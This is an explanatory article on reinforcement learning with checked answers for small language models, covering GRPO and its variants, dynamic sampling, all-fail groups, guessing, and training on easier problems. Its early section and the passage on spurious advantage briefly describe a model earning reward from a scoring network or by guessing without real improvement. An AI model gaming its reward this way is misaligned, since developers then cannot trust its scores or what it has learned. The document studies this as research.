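# On-policy reinforcement learning for small language models that rarely succeed

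## How a language model learns from checked answers

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by scoring its actions and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Since about 2024, developers have applied them to language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes many solutions, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), OpenAI's o1 and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 were the first models trained successfully this way, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

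The method needs the model to get some answers right by itself. A model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts; the largest open models have a trillion or more) might write eight solutions to a mathematics competition problem, all ending in a wrong answer. The program then returns eight zeros, and the training step has no correct solution to make more likely. If most of the training problems go this way, most of the computation is wasted. A good deal of research in 2025 and 2026 has tried to overcome this difficulty in small models, often with help from a stronger model or from ready-made solutions.

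### Tokens, rollouts and rewards

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a digit or a bracket. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, software draws one token at random from those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. A thousand-token solution takes a thousand such draws, so repeated attempts at the same problem produce different solutions. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

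In reinforcement learning, the policy, written π, is whatever chooses the actions. Here, the policy is the language model. The small model being trained is called the student, and a stronger model that writes solutions for it or scores its text is called the teacher.

A verifiable reward is a score, usually 1 or 0, that a program computes by checking the result. Lambert gives the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The rollout lists the primes, adds them, and puts 77 in a box, a typesetting convention that lets a simple text search extract the answer. The program compares it with the stored answer, 77, and returns 1. For code, the program runs the student's function on known inputs and checks the outputs.

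On a mathematics problem, this check covers only the final answer. A rollout that reaches the correct answer, 77, through two errors that cancel out earns 1. A rollout earns 0 if it reasons soundly but makes a mistake in the final addition, or if it puts the correct answer outside the box. Earlier training methods used a second neural network to score answers, and a student can learn to earn high scores from such a network without improving. A checking program is harder to exploit, but Verma (2026) cautions in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that if the program checks a stand-in for the real goal, training will improve performance on the stand-in.

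### From a mark to a change in the model

The rule that turns rewards into changes is the policy gradient. Write x for the problem, y for a rollout and θ for the student's parameters. Then the change in the parameters is

Δθ ∝ A(y) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

The first factor, A, is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the rollout scored than some baseline. The second factor is the direction to move the parameters to make this rollout more probable. A positive advantage raises the rollout's log-probability, a negative one lowers it, and an advantage further from zero produces a larger change.

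The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the update has one term per token, and every term has the same advantage A. This assigns credit crudely. If a wrong rollout has 800 tokens and goes wrong in ten of them, the other 790 get the same negative advantage. Only averaging over many rollouts corrects this, because sound steps also appear in rollouts that end correctly.

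The baseline is there to reduce noise. Lambert shows that subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, provided it does not depend on which rollout was sampled. The probabilities of all possible rollouts must sum to one, so an equal push on all of them cancels out on average. With the baseline subtracted, the update depends on how the rollout compares with what could have been expected on that problem.

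Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in early work on chat assistants, trains a second network to predict the reward. This value model is typically about as large as the student. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes less compute because it has no value model. GRPO samples a group of rollouts on the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline, so differences in difficulty between problems don't affect the comparison. The original experiment sampled 64 rollouts per question from a model with 7 billion parameters and raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The rewards in that run came from a learned scoring network, but later work on reasoning mostly used an answer checker instead.

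Suppose the student writes a group of eight rollouts and two are correct. The correct ones get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The positive advantages add up to 1.5 and the negative ones to −1.5. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be +0.875 and each of the other seven would have −0.125, so training pushes harder towards a correct rollout when correct rollouts are rarer. If none were correct, every reward would equal the average and every advantage would be zero.

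GRPO in its original form also divides these numbers by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. In the group with two correct rollouts, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the division gives extra weight to questions the student nearly always or nearly never gets right. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, keeps the plain difference. This is not obviously an improvement for hard problems, because, as Lambert points out, it gives less weight to questions on which only one or two rollouts succeed, and those may be the very ones worth learning from. A third method, DAPO, discards groups whose standard deviation is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that all three methods adjust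 the standard deviation, and that for right-or-wrong rewards it is exactly the size of the training update.

GRPO also takes the clipped probability ratio from PPO, which limits how far a batch of rollouts can move the student. Sampling is the slow part of training, so training runs commonly take one to four update steps on each batch before sampling a new one. After the first step, the student differs slightly from the model that generated the rollouts. The algorithm therefore divides each token's probability under the updated student by its probability when it was generated. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once this ratio rises above an upper limit, and a token with a negative advantage stops contributing once it falls below a lower limit. The limits are typically 1.2 and 0.8.

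The limits are proportional to a token's starting probability, so rare tokens can gain only a little. A token that started at a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before the clip acts, while one that started at 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. Lambert notes that this can slow the learning of important reasoning steps that the student seldom writes. The clip has no effect when training takes a single step per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, because the ratio is still 1.

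### Whose text the student learns from

All the training described so far is on-policy, meaning that the student trains on text it has just produced. Training is off-policy when the text comes from a teacher, a person or a much older version of the student. A second or third step on the same batch is slightly off-policy, because the student has changed since it produced the text, and the probability ratio is used to correct for that change.

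Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest off-policy method. It takes a finished text, such as an expert solution (a correct solution written by someone other than the student), and raises the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it. This is equivalent to the policy gradient in the formula above, applied to someone else's rollout with the advantage fixed at 1. SFT doesn't need samples from the student, so it still has a text to train on when the student never solves the problem.

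Copying an expert's solutions may not teach the student to solve problems itself. Verma fine-tuned a model on thousands of examples in which an expert searched the web, found the results inadequate, and searched again before answering. The model learned the format, but on a real question it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. One reason for such failures is that SFT trains the student only to continue text that somebody else wrote. If the student makes a small mistake when writing by itself, it soon has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, which makes further mistakes more likely.

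Distillation means training a smaller model on the output of a stronger one. Often this is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a teacher's solutions. In the older and stricter sense, the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at each token, which carries more information than the single token the teacher produced. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores every token.

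Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, sorts these methods by asking separately where the text comes from and where the training signal comes from:

| Method | Who writes the text | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | a person or a teacher, in advance | the tokens of that text |
| Offline distillation | the teacher | the teacher's tokens or probabilities |
| Reinforcement learning | the current student | a reward for the rollout |
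| On-policy distillation | the current student | the teacher's judgement of the student's text |

Neither column shows which method is better. Nie trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Its score started at 44.8% and rose to 51.2% with a gentle round of SFT, or to 47.2% with a light round of reinforcement learning. An aggressive round of SFT lowered it to 42.0% and also lowered the model's scores on two unrelated tests. These results come from one small model on problems it could already solve nearly half the time, so they are weak evidence about problems it almost never solves.

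### Small models and rare success

The number that matters most for on-policy training is the success rate, p, the probability that a single rollout on a given problem is correct. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct. For one problem, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

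A student that solves a problem one time in twenty (p = 0.05) has a pass@8 of about 34% and a pass@64 of about 96%. It fails all eight attempts about two times in three, so eight wrong answers, as in the opening example, do not show that a student cannot solve a problem.

In practice p is unknown, and putting the observed fraction of correct rollouts into the formula gives results that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. The usual remedy is to draw n rollouts, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k rollouts picked at random from the n, without repeats, include at least one correct one. With two correct out of eight, this gives a pass@4 of 79%, while the naive formula gives 68%. Published pass@k figures are averages over a set of problems, so a respectable average can hide many problems on which the student never succeeds.

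The main reason to train small models is cost. Lambert reports that training Olmo 3 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, ended with a run of nearly four weeks on 220 graphics processors (GPUs). Nie's experiments ran on a single RTX 3090, a gaming GPU. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) used one machine with four GPUs to train a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool. Training with GRPO and no teacher raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 9.2% to between 27.1% and 30.7%, averaged over seven benchmarks. Small models are also cheap to run, and they fit on a laptop or a company's own server, so users don't have to send private documents to an outside provider.

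Small models don't always have low success rates. A success rate depends on both the model and the problem, and can even depend on the wording around the question. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model, on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 38.2% when prompted with the bare questions, but 0.0% when the same questions were wrapped in another project's prompt format. They also measured pass@8 on 500 MATH questions for several models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, scored higher than DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 685 billion. They suspect that the Qwen models saw question-and-answer text during their original training, which would make them unusually ready for a test like this.

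Other things being equal, a smaller model usually succeeds less often on a given hard problem, and whoever trains it often has less computing power for extra attempts. But any model will rarely succeed if the problems are hard enough. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on difficult competition mathematics and saw zero reward on 70% of the training steps. He thought the run was broken and was ready to stop it, but then worked out that the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps.

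## Why failed attempts give so little to learn from

When all eight rollouts in a GRPO group are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the group adds nothing to the update, even if one rollout was wrong only because of a single arithmetic mistake. A group of eight correct rollouts also adds nothing, but the model has little left to learn on that problem.

Only the part of the update that comes from the reward is zero. Many training runs also use a KL penalty, a term that pulls the student back towards the model it started from. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) selected 190 MATH problems for which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's 512 rollouts were either all right or all wrong. When the model was trained on these problems alone, the advantage vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates, so most of the computation went into keeping the student where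 it was.

### When a group carries a signal

A group is informative only if it contains both correct and wrong rollouts. If each of G independent rollouts succeeds with probability p, all of them are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. That leaves

P(informative) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

On hard problems p^G is negligible, so the formula reduces to pass@G, the chance of at least one success. The table's last column gives the number of rollouts needed for an 80% chance of at least one success, roughly 1.6/p.

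| Success rate p | Informative groups, G = 8 | Informative groups, G = 64 | Rollouts for an 80% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | over 99.9% | 8 |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 16 |
| 5% | 34% | 96% | 32 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | about 160 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | about 1,600 |

Success rates this low arise easily when a solution has many steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the student gets each one right half the time, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. The student then succeeds once in 2^10 = 1,024 attempts. At 60% per step it would succeed about once in 165 attempts, and at 90% about once in three. In practice the student may notice a mistake and go back, but the example still shows how a modest weakness at each step can make correct answers very rare. This is also why it is appealing to give the student the first half of a solution. With five steps left, it would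 succeed once in 32 attempts.

Training sets mix easy and hard problems, so putting their average success rate into the formula overestimates the share of informative groups. If a student succeeds 40% of the time on half the problems and never on the other half, its average is 20%, but only 49% of its groups of eight are informative, compared with the 83% listed in the table for a 20% success rate.

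### How often small models fail completely

Half or more of the problems in a training set can be out of a model's reach at the start. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. With 32 tries per problem and up to 16,000 tokens per try, the model produced a correct rollout on fewer than half of them. A rollout that runs out of tokens before reaching its answer counts as a failure, so some problems can look harder than they are. Qu and colleagues found that these problems cause little trouble in training, because the model learns to write more briefly.

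Groups in which every attempt fails become less common during training but don't disappear. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two collections of mathematics problems, MATH and Numina 1.5, with groups of 16 attempts per problem. Nearly 45% of the groups had no successful attempt early in training, and about 35% still had none at the end.

Some published figures count all-correct groups along with all-fail groups, so they overstate the share of failures. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would carry no signal on Big-Math, which has 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged a GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight and found no signal in 58.8% of them. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training. An improving model should produce fewer all-fail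 groups, so the rise probably comes from problems it had learned to solve every time.

It is unclear whether all-fail groups hold the student back. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain and a stronger version of GRPO at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the student saved during training. For each version, it recorded the share of problems with no correct rollout and the test score as a fraction of the better version's score. The two measures had a strong negative correlation of −0.86, but a better student fails completely on fewer problems, so better performance may lower the all-fail share rather than the reverse. The comparison also covers only two training methods, and successive checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

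An intervention would give better evidence of how all-fail groups affect accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' method raised the proportion of problems with at least one success by 26%, yet final accuracy was only slightly better than with GRPO. The method also cut the number of rollouts used in each update from 16 per problem to about 4.6, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of all-fail groups. It did halve the computation, which is reason enough to care about all-fail groups.

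### Zeros with other causes

A long run of zeros may have little to do with how hard the problems are. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) tested OLMo-2, a 1-billion-parameter model, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. With a prompt that only described the answer format, the model got 0.08% right. At that rate, about 40 of 6,400 groups of eight attempts would be informative. Most of the outputs had the right format, but many contained no real answer, and one just repeated the question. A prompt with three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, enough to make 80% of groups informative by the formula.

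Hou also trained the model on the bare question, without the examples, where its initial success rate was 0.23%. At that rate, each training step had an average of 0.6 correct rollouts out of 256. Two runs that differed only in their random seed reached 8.9% and 1.3% after 80 steps. When successes are this scarce, the outcome depends heavily on which ones occur first, so a single run per method is very weak evidence for comparing training methods.

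Training can also fail in very small models when rewards are plentiful. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) used PPO to train models with 70 to 410 million parameters. A learned network scored the models' text, so rewards did not depend on rare correct answers. Some software silently froze the small set of added parameters that training was supposed to adjust, so the run produced rollouts and computed updates without changing the model. In models under 200 million parameters, a low-precision number format made PPO's probability ratio exceed a million in the first steps. In other runs, errors in the learned scores led the model to produce incoherent text.

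Haque and colleagues recommend starting only from a model with a perplexity below 20, meaning that its average uncertainty about the next token is less than that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Their tests used stories, news and encyclopedia text, so the threshold may not apply to mathematics. Either way, it is worth ruling out the software faults before attributing the failures to the problems.

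### Why a rare success is weak evidence

Suppose the student does finally get one right. It may have guessed, and a lucky guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, split the success rate into two parts:

p = r + (1 − r) · g

Here r is the chance that a student reaches the answer by reasoning, and g is the chance that it gets the answer some other way, such as guessing, when reasoning fails. If r is 0.1% and g is 1%, the student succeeds in about 1.1% of attempts, and ten of every eleven successes are guesses.

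GRPO gives these successes the largest advantages. Because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts. One success in a group of 16 gets √15 ≈ 3.87, while each correct rollout in an evenly split group gets 1. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because it limits the probability ratio, not the advantage. Wang and colleagues call the part of the advantage that is due to guessing a spurious advantage.

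A model that guesses at random will get 25% of four-option multiple-choice questions right, and it can guess the answers to some mathematics problems too. Wang and colleagues found that always answering "2" scores 2.69% on the MATH training set. They classed 56% of the problems as having answers from a small enough set to guess, such as whole numbers between −100 and 100 or simple fractions. That share falls from 69% at the easiest level to 46% at the hardest, so hard problems are somewhat less open to guessing.

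The effect is small only when r is much larger than g. Wang and colleagues consider it small in open-answer mathematics because g is close to zero there, but if the student almost never solves a problem by reasoning, even a guess rate of 0.5% can account for most of its successes.

Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct rollout an advantage of 1, however rare it is, and scales the penalties on wrong rollouts so that the advantages sum to zero. When they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH, SignBalance averaged 36.6% over eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.2% for GRPO and 36.3% for DAPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, its lead over GRPO shrank to one point, 43.8% against 42.8%. The gains at the smaller size were largest on multiple-choice tests, as the theory predicts, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. The 0.5-billion-parameter results are somewhat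 inflated because they come from the checkpoint that did best on the same eight benchmarks.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) makes the opposite argument, that GRPO gives rare successes on hard problems too little weight. It took 50 MATH problems that Qwen3-4B-Base had solved exactly once in eight rollouts and sampled each 128 times. On 24 of them the success rate was below one in eight, so the group average had made the problem look easier than it was, and the correct rollout's advantage was too small. On the other 26 the rate was one in eight or higher. On DAPO-Math-17k, only 15 of 50 problems fell below. The bias is real for the hardest problems, but a single success in eight is poor evidence that a problem is one of them. The two arguments are compatible, because a success on a very hard problem should get a large weight if it came from reasoning and hardly any if it was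 a guess, but the reward is the same in both cases.

False successes may do little harm when real ones are common. When Hou flipped 10% of the checker's verdicts at random, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement that an accurate checker gave. The student began with a success rate of about 18%, so roughly two in three rewarded rollouts were correct. At a success rate of 1%, only one in twelve rewarded rollouts would be correct with the same flips. Random flips also reward all kinds of wrong answers, so their effects tend to cancel out, whereas a habit of guessing small whole numbers earns rewards on one problem after another.

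### Discarding the uninformative groups

The best-known response to silent groups, those whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO* (2025). The training program samples more problems than it needs, discards the silent groups, and continues until it has a full batch of mixed groups. Leaving silent groups in the batch would make the average update smaller and noisier.

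In the original experiment, the student was Qwen2.5-32B, tested on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition. A run with DAPO's other changes scored 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised this to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. The stated motivation was the growing number of problems that the student always solved. Dropping those problems doesn't reduce what the student learns, but the same filter also removes the problems it never solves.

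Dynamic sampling saves updates, but the student still has to generate the rollouts that the program discards. If 35% of groups give no learning signal, filling a batch takes about 1.5 times as many groups. If every problem had a success rate of 1%, it would take 13 times as many groups of eight. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), on a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports generating up to 3 to 9 times more samples per batch. The DAPO paper reports that total training time barely changed, partly because the student reached the same accuracy in fewer steps. It also notes that the longest rollouts usually determine generation time, so extra ones can run alongside them. A single GPU with no spare capacity would have much less room to run extra rollouts in parallel.

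For hard problems, the worse consequence is that easier problems fill most of the batch. If half the problems in a training set have a success rate of 20% and half have 1%, then with groups of eight, the filter keeps 83% of the groups from the easier half and 7.7% from the harder half. About 92% of each batch therefore comes from the easier half. If the harder half has a success rate of 0.1%, its share of the batch drops to about 1%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes the same criticism, that a fixed group size pushes training towards problems of medium difficulty.

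*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) objects that the filter also changes the balance between reward and penalty. A correct rollout on a hard problem is almost certain to be in a mixed group, so filtering leaves its expected advantage nearly unchanged. A wrong rollout is usually in an all-fail group, where its advantage is zero. Once the filter removes those groups, every remaining wrong rollout has a negative advantage. Filtering therefore multiplies the expected penalty on a wrong rollout by a factor that grows without limit as p approaches zero, though the penalty itself stays modest, at about 0.38 in a group of eight with one success. The paper concludes that the student learns more to avoid the wrong answers it has seen than to repeat the correct ones. However, the calculation applies to the average rollout, and within each remaining group the positive and negative advantages still add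 up to zero, as they did before filtering.

Dynamic sampling doesn't always improve accuracy. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that, with groups of eight, accuracy peaked around step 75, and training then did better without dynamic sampling than with it. The paper suggests that the filter can remove a problem's correct rollouts and leave the wrong ones. But DAPO's rule keeps or discards whole groups, so either this explanation is wrong or the experiment tested a different filter.

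### Sampling more rollouts

A larger group of attempts is more likely to include a success, but the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the success rate. At a success rate of 0.1%, an 80% chance of at least one correct attempt requires about 1,600 attempts. With a limit of 16,000 tokens each, that could mean 26 million tokens for one problem in one training step.

The update from that single success would also be small. By Bay and Yearick's identity, the size of a problem's update depends on the standard deviation of its rewards, which is 0.5 for a group of eight rollouts with four successes and 0.025 for one success in 1,600. Other things being equal, the student would generate 200 times as many rollouts for an update one twentieth the size. At a 5% success rate, Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight gives 54% of the average update from an unlimited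 group. Reaching 95% of that update takes 69 rollouts, compared with 11 for a problem the student solves half the time.

Easy problems need few rollouts, so a program can use fewer on them and more on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues' method starts with eight rollouts per problem, then gives each problem with no success two more at a time until a rollout is correct or the shared budget runs out. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) also samples in stages and stops at the first success. If every attempt fails, it replaces one with a correct solution that the student wrote earlier in training, if one exists.

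These methods help with problems the student solves occasionally, but a problem it has never solved has no earlier solution to reuse. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success still takes 1/p attempts on average, or 1,000 when p is 0.1%. Other methods are meant to raise p, through easier problems, pass@k objectives or entropy bonuses that reward varied output.

### Training on failures alone

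All-fail groups still contain information. Failed attempts include many correct steps, but the final-answer reward doesn't identify them. Yu and colleagues had a separate language model judge each step in a GRPO-trained student's solutions to 500 MATH problems, without seeing whether the final answer was right. It judged 51.5% of the steps in failed solutions to be correct and 6.6% of the steps in successful ones to be wrong.

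The simplest way to get an update from an all-fail group is to raise the baseline above zero. When all eight rollouts in a group fail, Zhang and colleagues estimate the success rate as (0 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.1 instead of 0. Every rollout then scores below the baseline, so training makes all of them less likely, including their correct steps.

Making a wrong answer less likely does little to make the right one more likely. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a token has a negative advantage, the update lowers the model's score for that token and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the model gives two wrong tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.39, gives the correct token 0.01, and samples the most likely one. After a small update, about 99.5% of the probability taken from that token goes to the other wrong token. Repeated failures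 would eventually rule out both wrong tokens, but a solution hundreds of tokens long has far too many wrong versions to rule out this way.

Feng and colleagues use failures more selectively, by penalizing confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. They begin by treating the student's own probabilities as predictions of whether an answer is correct, and derive the training update that would make those predictions more accurate. The result is the ordinary policy gradient plus a penalty on each wrong answer that grows with the student's confidence in it. They measure confidence c as the geometric mean of the rollout's token probabilities, so that long solutions don't look unconfident merely because they are long. In an all-fail group of G rollouts, each one gets the reward

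−(1/G) · c / (2m − c)

where m is the highest confidence in the group. The most confident rollout gets −1/G, and one with half that confidence gets a third of the penalty. The method then subtracts the group's average and multiplies the result by 0.25, so that these groups count for less than groups with a real success.

Subtracting the average gives a positive advantage to a wrong rollout if the student was less confident in it than in the others, so training makes that rollout more likely. This is intended to encourage exploration, moving the student away from its most likely mistake and towards other approaches, one of which may work.

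The method improved results somewhat. After training on MATH and DAPO's problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 56.6% on the MATH test set, compared with 54.1% for GRPO, and Qwen-2.5-3B scored 68.6%, compared with 67.1%. Both comparisons average two runs. The share of test problems that Llama failed in all 16 attempts fell from 27.3% to 24.7%, so most of those problems remained unsolved. These figures also include the effect of changing the penalties in mixed groups. In a single run on different training data, applying the method to all-fail groups alone raised accuracy from 56.9% to 58.1%, and applying it everywhere gave 58.6%, so the all-fail groups contributed much of the gain.

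Low confidence is only a rough way to choose which failures to encourage, because a hesitant wrong answer may be no closer to the solution than a confident one. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes a signal more closely tied to correctness. Before training, the method collects correct and wrong rollouts and looks for a direction in the model's activations that separates them. During training, it ranks failed rollouts by how far their activations lie along that direction. The correct rollouts must come from problems the model sometimes solves, so ranking failures on problems it never solves relies on good reasoning producing similar activations in both cases.

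## Training on hard problems without outside solutions

A student that almost never solves a problem may still learn to solve it without seeing anyone else's solution. It could practice on easier problems first, or its training could reward more varied attempts in the hope that one succeeds. Two studies tested both ideas, one on a puzzle and the other on competition mathematics. Rewarding variety did not help in either study. Practicing on easier problems let the student solve hard puzzles it had never solved before, but held it back on hard mathematics.

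### A puzzle the student never solves

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) uses a puzzle with adjustable difficulty. Several chains of numbered nodes branch out from a central node. The student gets a list of which nodes are connected and has to write out the path from the center to the end of one particular branch. The hard version has ten branches, and each path is ten nodes long. A student can solve the puzzle without outside knowledge by following one branch to its end and, if that is the wrong end, going back to the center and trying the next.

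The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved the hard version. A model that could follow a branch without mistakes would succeed one time in ten by picking a branch at random, so this student presumably made mistakes while following the branches. Training with Dr. GRPO left its success rate at zero, as expected when every attempt in every group fails.

Prakash and Buvanesh then tried three methods meant to help a model learn more from sparse rewards. The first, VinePPO, scores each step of a solution separately. It has the student write several continuations from just before the step and several from just after it, and credits the step with any rise in the success rate. If every continuation fails, both success rates are zero, so the step's score is zero too.

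The second method, progress rewards, uses another model, called the prover, to write the continuations. Training with the standard prover, which takes the best of four attempts by the untrained student, also failed. Prakash and Buvanesh replaced it with two stronger provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles. About half of the steps or slightly more then received a nonzero score, but the student still solved nothing, and its output often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the student. A step may help a stronger model finish the puzzle without helping the student.

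The third method rewards the student for getting at least one of N attempts right, which is meant to encourage variety. When failure is almost certain, its formula puts very large weights on the penalties for wrong attempts. In a follow-up run on smaller graphs, these weights again reduced the student's output to repeated characters. A stronger KL penalty prevented the collapse, but the success rate stayed at zero.

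All the methods worked on a version with three branches and three-node paths, which the student could already solve about 20% of the time, so these failures don't seem to come from faulty code. On that version, VinePPO needed fewer training steps than Dr. GRPO.

### Which easier puzzles helped

Prakash and Buvanesh next went back to plain Dr. GRPO and changed only the training set, mixing easier puzzles with the hard ones in equal numbers. Whether this worked depended on which easier puzzles they added.

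| Easier puzzles in the mixture | Hard puzzles | What the student learned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches, 5-node paths | solved | to search several branches |
| 2 branches, 5-node paths | not solved | to try two branches and then answer |
| 5 branches, 2-node paths | not solved | to look up the answer in the list of connections |
| all three kinds | solved | to solve every kind in the mixture |

In the two mixtures that failed, the average reward leveled off near 0.5 because the student solved the easier half of the puzzles and none of the hard half. It had learned a shortcut that worked only on the easier puzzles. The result in the last row is the most useful in practice, since it means a developer with puzzles of many difficulties doesn't need to know in advance which ones will help.

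Of the two stronger provers, one trained only on easier puzzles, with five branches and five-node paths, and solved about 65% of the hard puzzles. The other trained on an equal mixture of easier and hard puzzles and solved about 85%. Most of the skill therefore carried over from the easier puzzles, and training on hard puzzles raised the success rate by about 20 points once the student could sometimes solve them.

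Prakash and Buvanesh's explanation is that the student learns skills, such as following a branch without inventing nodes or returning to the center after a wrong turn. Once the student can do these things reliably, a random attempt at a hard puzzle is a short sequence of skills, which is much more likely to succeed than a long sequence of unreliable tokens.

A theoretical result from Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, fits this account. Using a small, simplified model of path-finding in graphs, they proved that with rewards of 1 and 0 and no KL penalty, a policy-gradient step is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the student's own correct attempts. Reinforcement learning adds fresh data, because an improving student finds correct paths that it could not find earlier. A student with no correct attempts can't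 start this cycle, but easier puzzles supply its first correct attempts.

The experiment covers only one puzzle and one model. It shows that a student can go from never solving a problem to solving it by practice alone, if it can already solve some easier problems that need the same skills. It doesn't show that practice works better than imitation, because supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions also helped on this puzzle, as Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) report in a blog post about the experiment.

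### Encouraging variety on hard mathematics

Qu and colleagues ran similar tests on mathematics before proposing to show part of a human solution to the student. Their student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, is much stronger than the one in the puzzle study and solves 48% of the problems in AIME 2025 on the first attempt. They collected 256 hard problems, each of which the student had failed 128 times in a row with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. Then they tried three ways to make the student's attempts more varied.

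The first was an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly the student spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and the bonus rewards higher entropy. With the bonus, the share of problems that the student failed in all eight attempts stayed close to the share under plain reinforcement learning. Entropy rose out of control early in training and never came back down, so the student's choice of tokens became increasingly random.

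The second was looser clipping, which lets training raise the probability of rare tokens further on each batch. This should help the student learn from a rare success, but it too drove entropy up without making more problems solvable. Qu and colleagues argue that one or a few updates can't make the student reproduce a solution it was very unlikely to write. The updates raise the probability of some of the solution's tokens, often words such as "Wait" or "maybe" that mark a change of direction, and lower the probability of what the student would normally write. Over many steps, this raises entropy without teaching the student the solution.

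The third was a pass@k objective, which rewards the student for getting at least one of k attempts right, much like the third method in the puzzle study. In the version that Qu and colleagues used, a wrong rollout also earns reward when other rollouts in its group succeed. In a group of eight with one success, each wrong rollout gets 43% of the correct one's reward when k = 4. When k = 8, all eight get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the correct one. If all eight fail, every reward is zero whatever the value of k. Raising k lowered both the average score and the number of hard problems solved.

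Plain reinforcement learning did much better than these attempts to improve on it might suggest. The table gives percentage scores for different training sets, some of which mix in easier problems that the student solved about 30% of the time. HMMT is a mathematics tournament, usually harder than AIME.

| Training set | Hard problems, pass@1 / pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
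| none (starting model) | 0.57 / 7.42 | 48.13 | 29.06 |
| 256 hard | 13.55 / 32.89 | 49.58 | 31.04 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.22 / 23.81 | 57.19 | 37.19 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.24 / 25.12 | 61.88 | 37.03 |

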